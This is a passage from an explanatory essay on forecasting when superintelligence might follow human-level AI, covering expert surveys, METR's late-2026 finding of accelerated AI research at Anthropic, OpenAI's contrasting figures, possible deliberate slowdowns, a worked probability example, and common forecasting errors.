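| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |

Only the first row is close to the "typical person" in the plateau claim. The last row covers a single occupation, so a 2027 date for it conflicts less than it seems to with a 2050 date for all non-physical occupations.

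The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the level of capability it asks about. Grace and colleagues asked the same group of 2,778 researchers when machines could do every task and when they could fully automate every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

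The Metaculus forecast has moved later, while most others have moved earlier. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it stood at mid-2030 in February 2025. By July 2026 the forecast date had slipped by more than two years, although models had improved a great deal in between. The question's robotics test may be one reason, because a language model can get far better at mathematics without getting any better at handling objects.

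### Forecasts of what follows

Müller and Bostrom's survey is old, but it separated the arrival of human-level AI from the speed of progress afterward better than most later surveys. They asked people to assume that human-level AI exists, then to give the chance that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" follows within 2 years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

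The surveyed groups disagreed strongly about the longer period. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 90%, while the most cited researchers in the field gave 50%. Only 170 of the 549 people invited took part, and the two groups with the highest response rates had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised. The combined median therefore depends partly on who chose to answer. It is also a forecast about AI that beats individuals, a lower bar than beating large groups of experts.

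AI Impacts put similar questions to much larger groups. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI. In 2023, a majority of those asked by Grace and colleagues gave at least an even chance that a particular argument was broadly right: that a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Researchers as a group have thus treated both fast and slow progress after human level as serious possibilities for over a decade.

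METR (2025) tried a more detailed version with the Forecasting Research Institute. They described several hypothetical AI results to 8 experts and 10 superforecasters and asked how much faster progress would become if those results occurred. Conditional questions like these suit the problem well, but with only 18 people the study was a pilot.

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If they are right, AI could go from mastering one profession to mastering nearly all of them within months. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

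### The evidence of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues published that forecast five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was the largest single influence on it. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that about 80% of the increase came from using AI in research. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so using AI would by itself have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

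This surprised people who already expected rapid progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

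| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

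The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they aren't independent. Most of the evidence comes from one company, and several of the methods rely on METR's estimate, so if that estimate is too high, they will all be wrong. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't judge how serious these problems are.

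OpenAI published figures on 18 November that point to a much smaller change. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the period since late 2024. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's models against the whole industry's and the two periods overlap. Still, if AI had doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase.

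In the same study, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's researchers said people had still supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models. So the agents' share of the routine work has doubled while the pace of progress has changed little, as one would expect if good ideas or experiments are the bottleneck. But this bottleneck could disappear quickly. One researcher told OpenAI that he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

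Reactions to November's evidence range widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". It also reports critics' reply that recent gains depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz takes a middle position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His wider range seems more reasonable than the confidence of Lifland and colleagues because the findings from Anthropic and OpenAI are so far apart.

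Past accuracy is only a limited guide to whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect short-term progress to be faster than the typical expert thinks. But Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted the AI progress of 2025 about equally well. The two groups mostly disagree about what follows from good test scores, so we can't tell which is right from their short-term forecasts of those scores.

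### A plateau by choice

Companies or governments might decide to stop developing AI, which could make all these forecasts wrong regardless of what AI can do. OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026 and paused work on its most capable models again in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

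So far these calls have had little visible effect on the pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei made his appeal while METR was inside his company measuring how much it had sped up. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, too little to show up in a yearly trend. OpenAI says that rapid recursive improvement isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue, but it also aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

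A longer slowdown would need enforcement, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, or develop ways to pause particular research in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

Dividing progress by effort can help show whether progress slowed because developers chose to pause or because they reached a limit. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year and stops training for six months. It gains 7 points that year, which is still 14 points per year of training. If it had trained all year and gained 7 points, something else would be slowing it down. If developers who didn't pause keep improving beyond that level, there is no ceiling there.

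The form of the restriction matters too. A limit on training new models would leave companies free to run more copies of the old ones. Single systems would then stop improving while groups kept growing, as expected under the third position, but because of politics.

### A forecast from start to finish

The following forecast uses invented numbers to show how these parts fit together. The question is whether superintelligence will exist within five years of the first single system that matches a typical person on most tasks, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress.

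The forecaster starts with a probability for each position and then sees a new result. In one year, the best single system has doubled the share of a fixed set of unsolved research problems that it can solve without human help, using the same amount of computation. The forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance if single systems keep growing and a 20% chance under each of the other positions, which makes it three times as likely under continued growth.

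| Position | Starting probability | Chance of the result | Updated probability | Chance of superintelligence within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard plateau | 15% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Soft cap | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Growth through groups | 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Growth of single systems | 25% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Each updated probability is the starting probability times the chance of the result, divided by the sum of all four such products. For single systems, the product is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The other three products add up to 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the updated probability for single systems is 0.15/0.30, or 50%.

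The forecast is the average of the last column, weighted by the probability of each position. It was 0 + 3 + 12 + 15 = 30% before the result and is 0 + 2 + 8 + 30 = 40% after it. The result doubled the probability of continued growth but raised the forecast by only ten points, because groups might have reached superintelligence anyway, and single systems that keep growing might still take longer than five years to reach it.

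To turn this forecast of speed into a date, the forecaster also needs to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. If there is a 70% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that superintelligence follows within five years, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2033 is at least 0.7 × 40% = 28%. This assumes that an early arrival doesn't change the speed afterwards. If there is also a 20% chance of a lasting deliberate slowdown, which would cut the 28% to 8%, the overall figure is 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 8% = 24%.

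Suppose the forecaster adopts a stricter measure of human level, under which a single system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. No system ever reaches this level under a hard plateau or if only groups keep growing. In those cases the five-year period never begins, even if a group becomes superintelligent. Suppose also that single systems reach the stricter level in half of the soft-cap cases and in all cases of continued growth, which together make up 10 + 50 = 60 points of probability. Systems at this level are closer to superintelligence, so it follows within five years in 43 of those 60 points. The probability of superintelligence within five years of human-level AI therefore rises from 40% to 72%, although superintelligence doesn't arrive earlier in any scenario.

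### Common mistakes

- **Counting the same evidence twice.** If the forecaster reads about the research result in a newspaper and again on a blog, and updates both times, the probability of continued growth rises to 75% instead of 50%. The many forecasts that became shorter after METR's report are also largely one piece of evidence.
- **Taking a forecast of arrival for a forecast of speed.** Someone who expects human-level AI in 2027 may think that superintelligence will take another 50 years. Someone who expects it in 2050 may think that superintelligence will follow within weeks.
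- **Working out the gap from unrelated answers.** In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October, 22.3% said that human-level AI already exists and 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These shares don't show how long any of the researchers expects the step from one to the other to take.
- **Reading a share of people as a probability.** The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario and later corrected the wording. An expert who is sure that a quarter of the panel will say so, and that they will be wrong, would give nearly the same answer.
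- **Leaving out a condition.** "Probably in 2027" and "probably in 2027 if nobody slows development" are different forecasts, and the difference grows as a slowdown becomes more likely.
- **Treating the median as the expected date.** Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the rate quickly become large errors in the result, so a median may be of little use for decisions. If ability has to grow a thousandfold, that takes about ten years when it doubles every year and five when it doubles every six months. A plan based only on the midpoint would fail in both cases.
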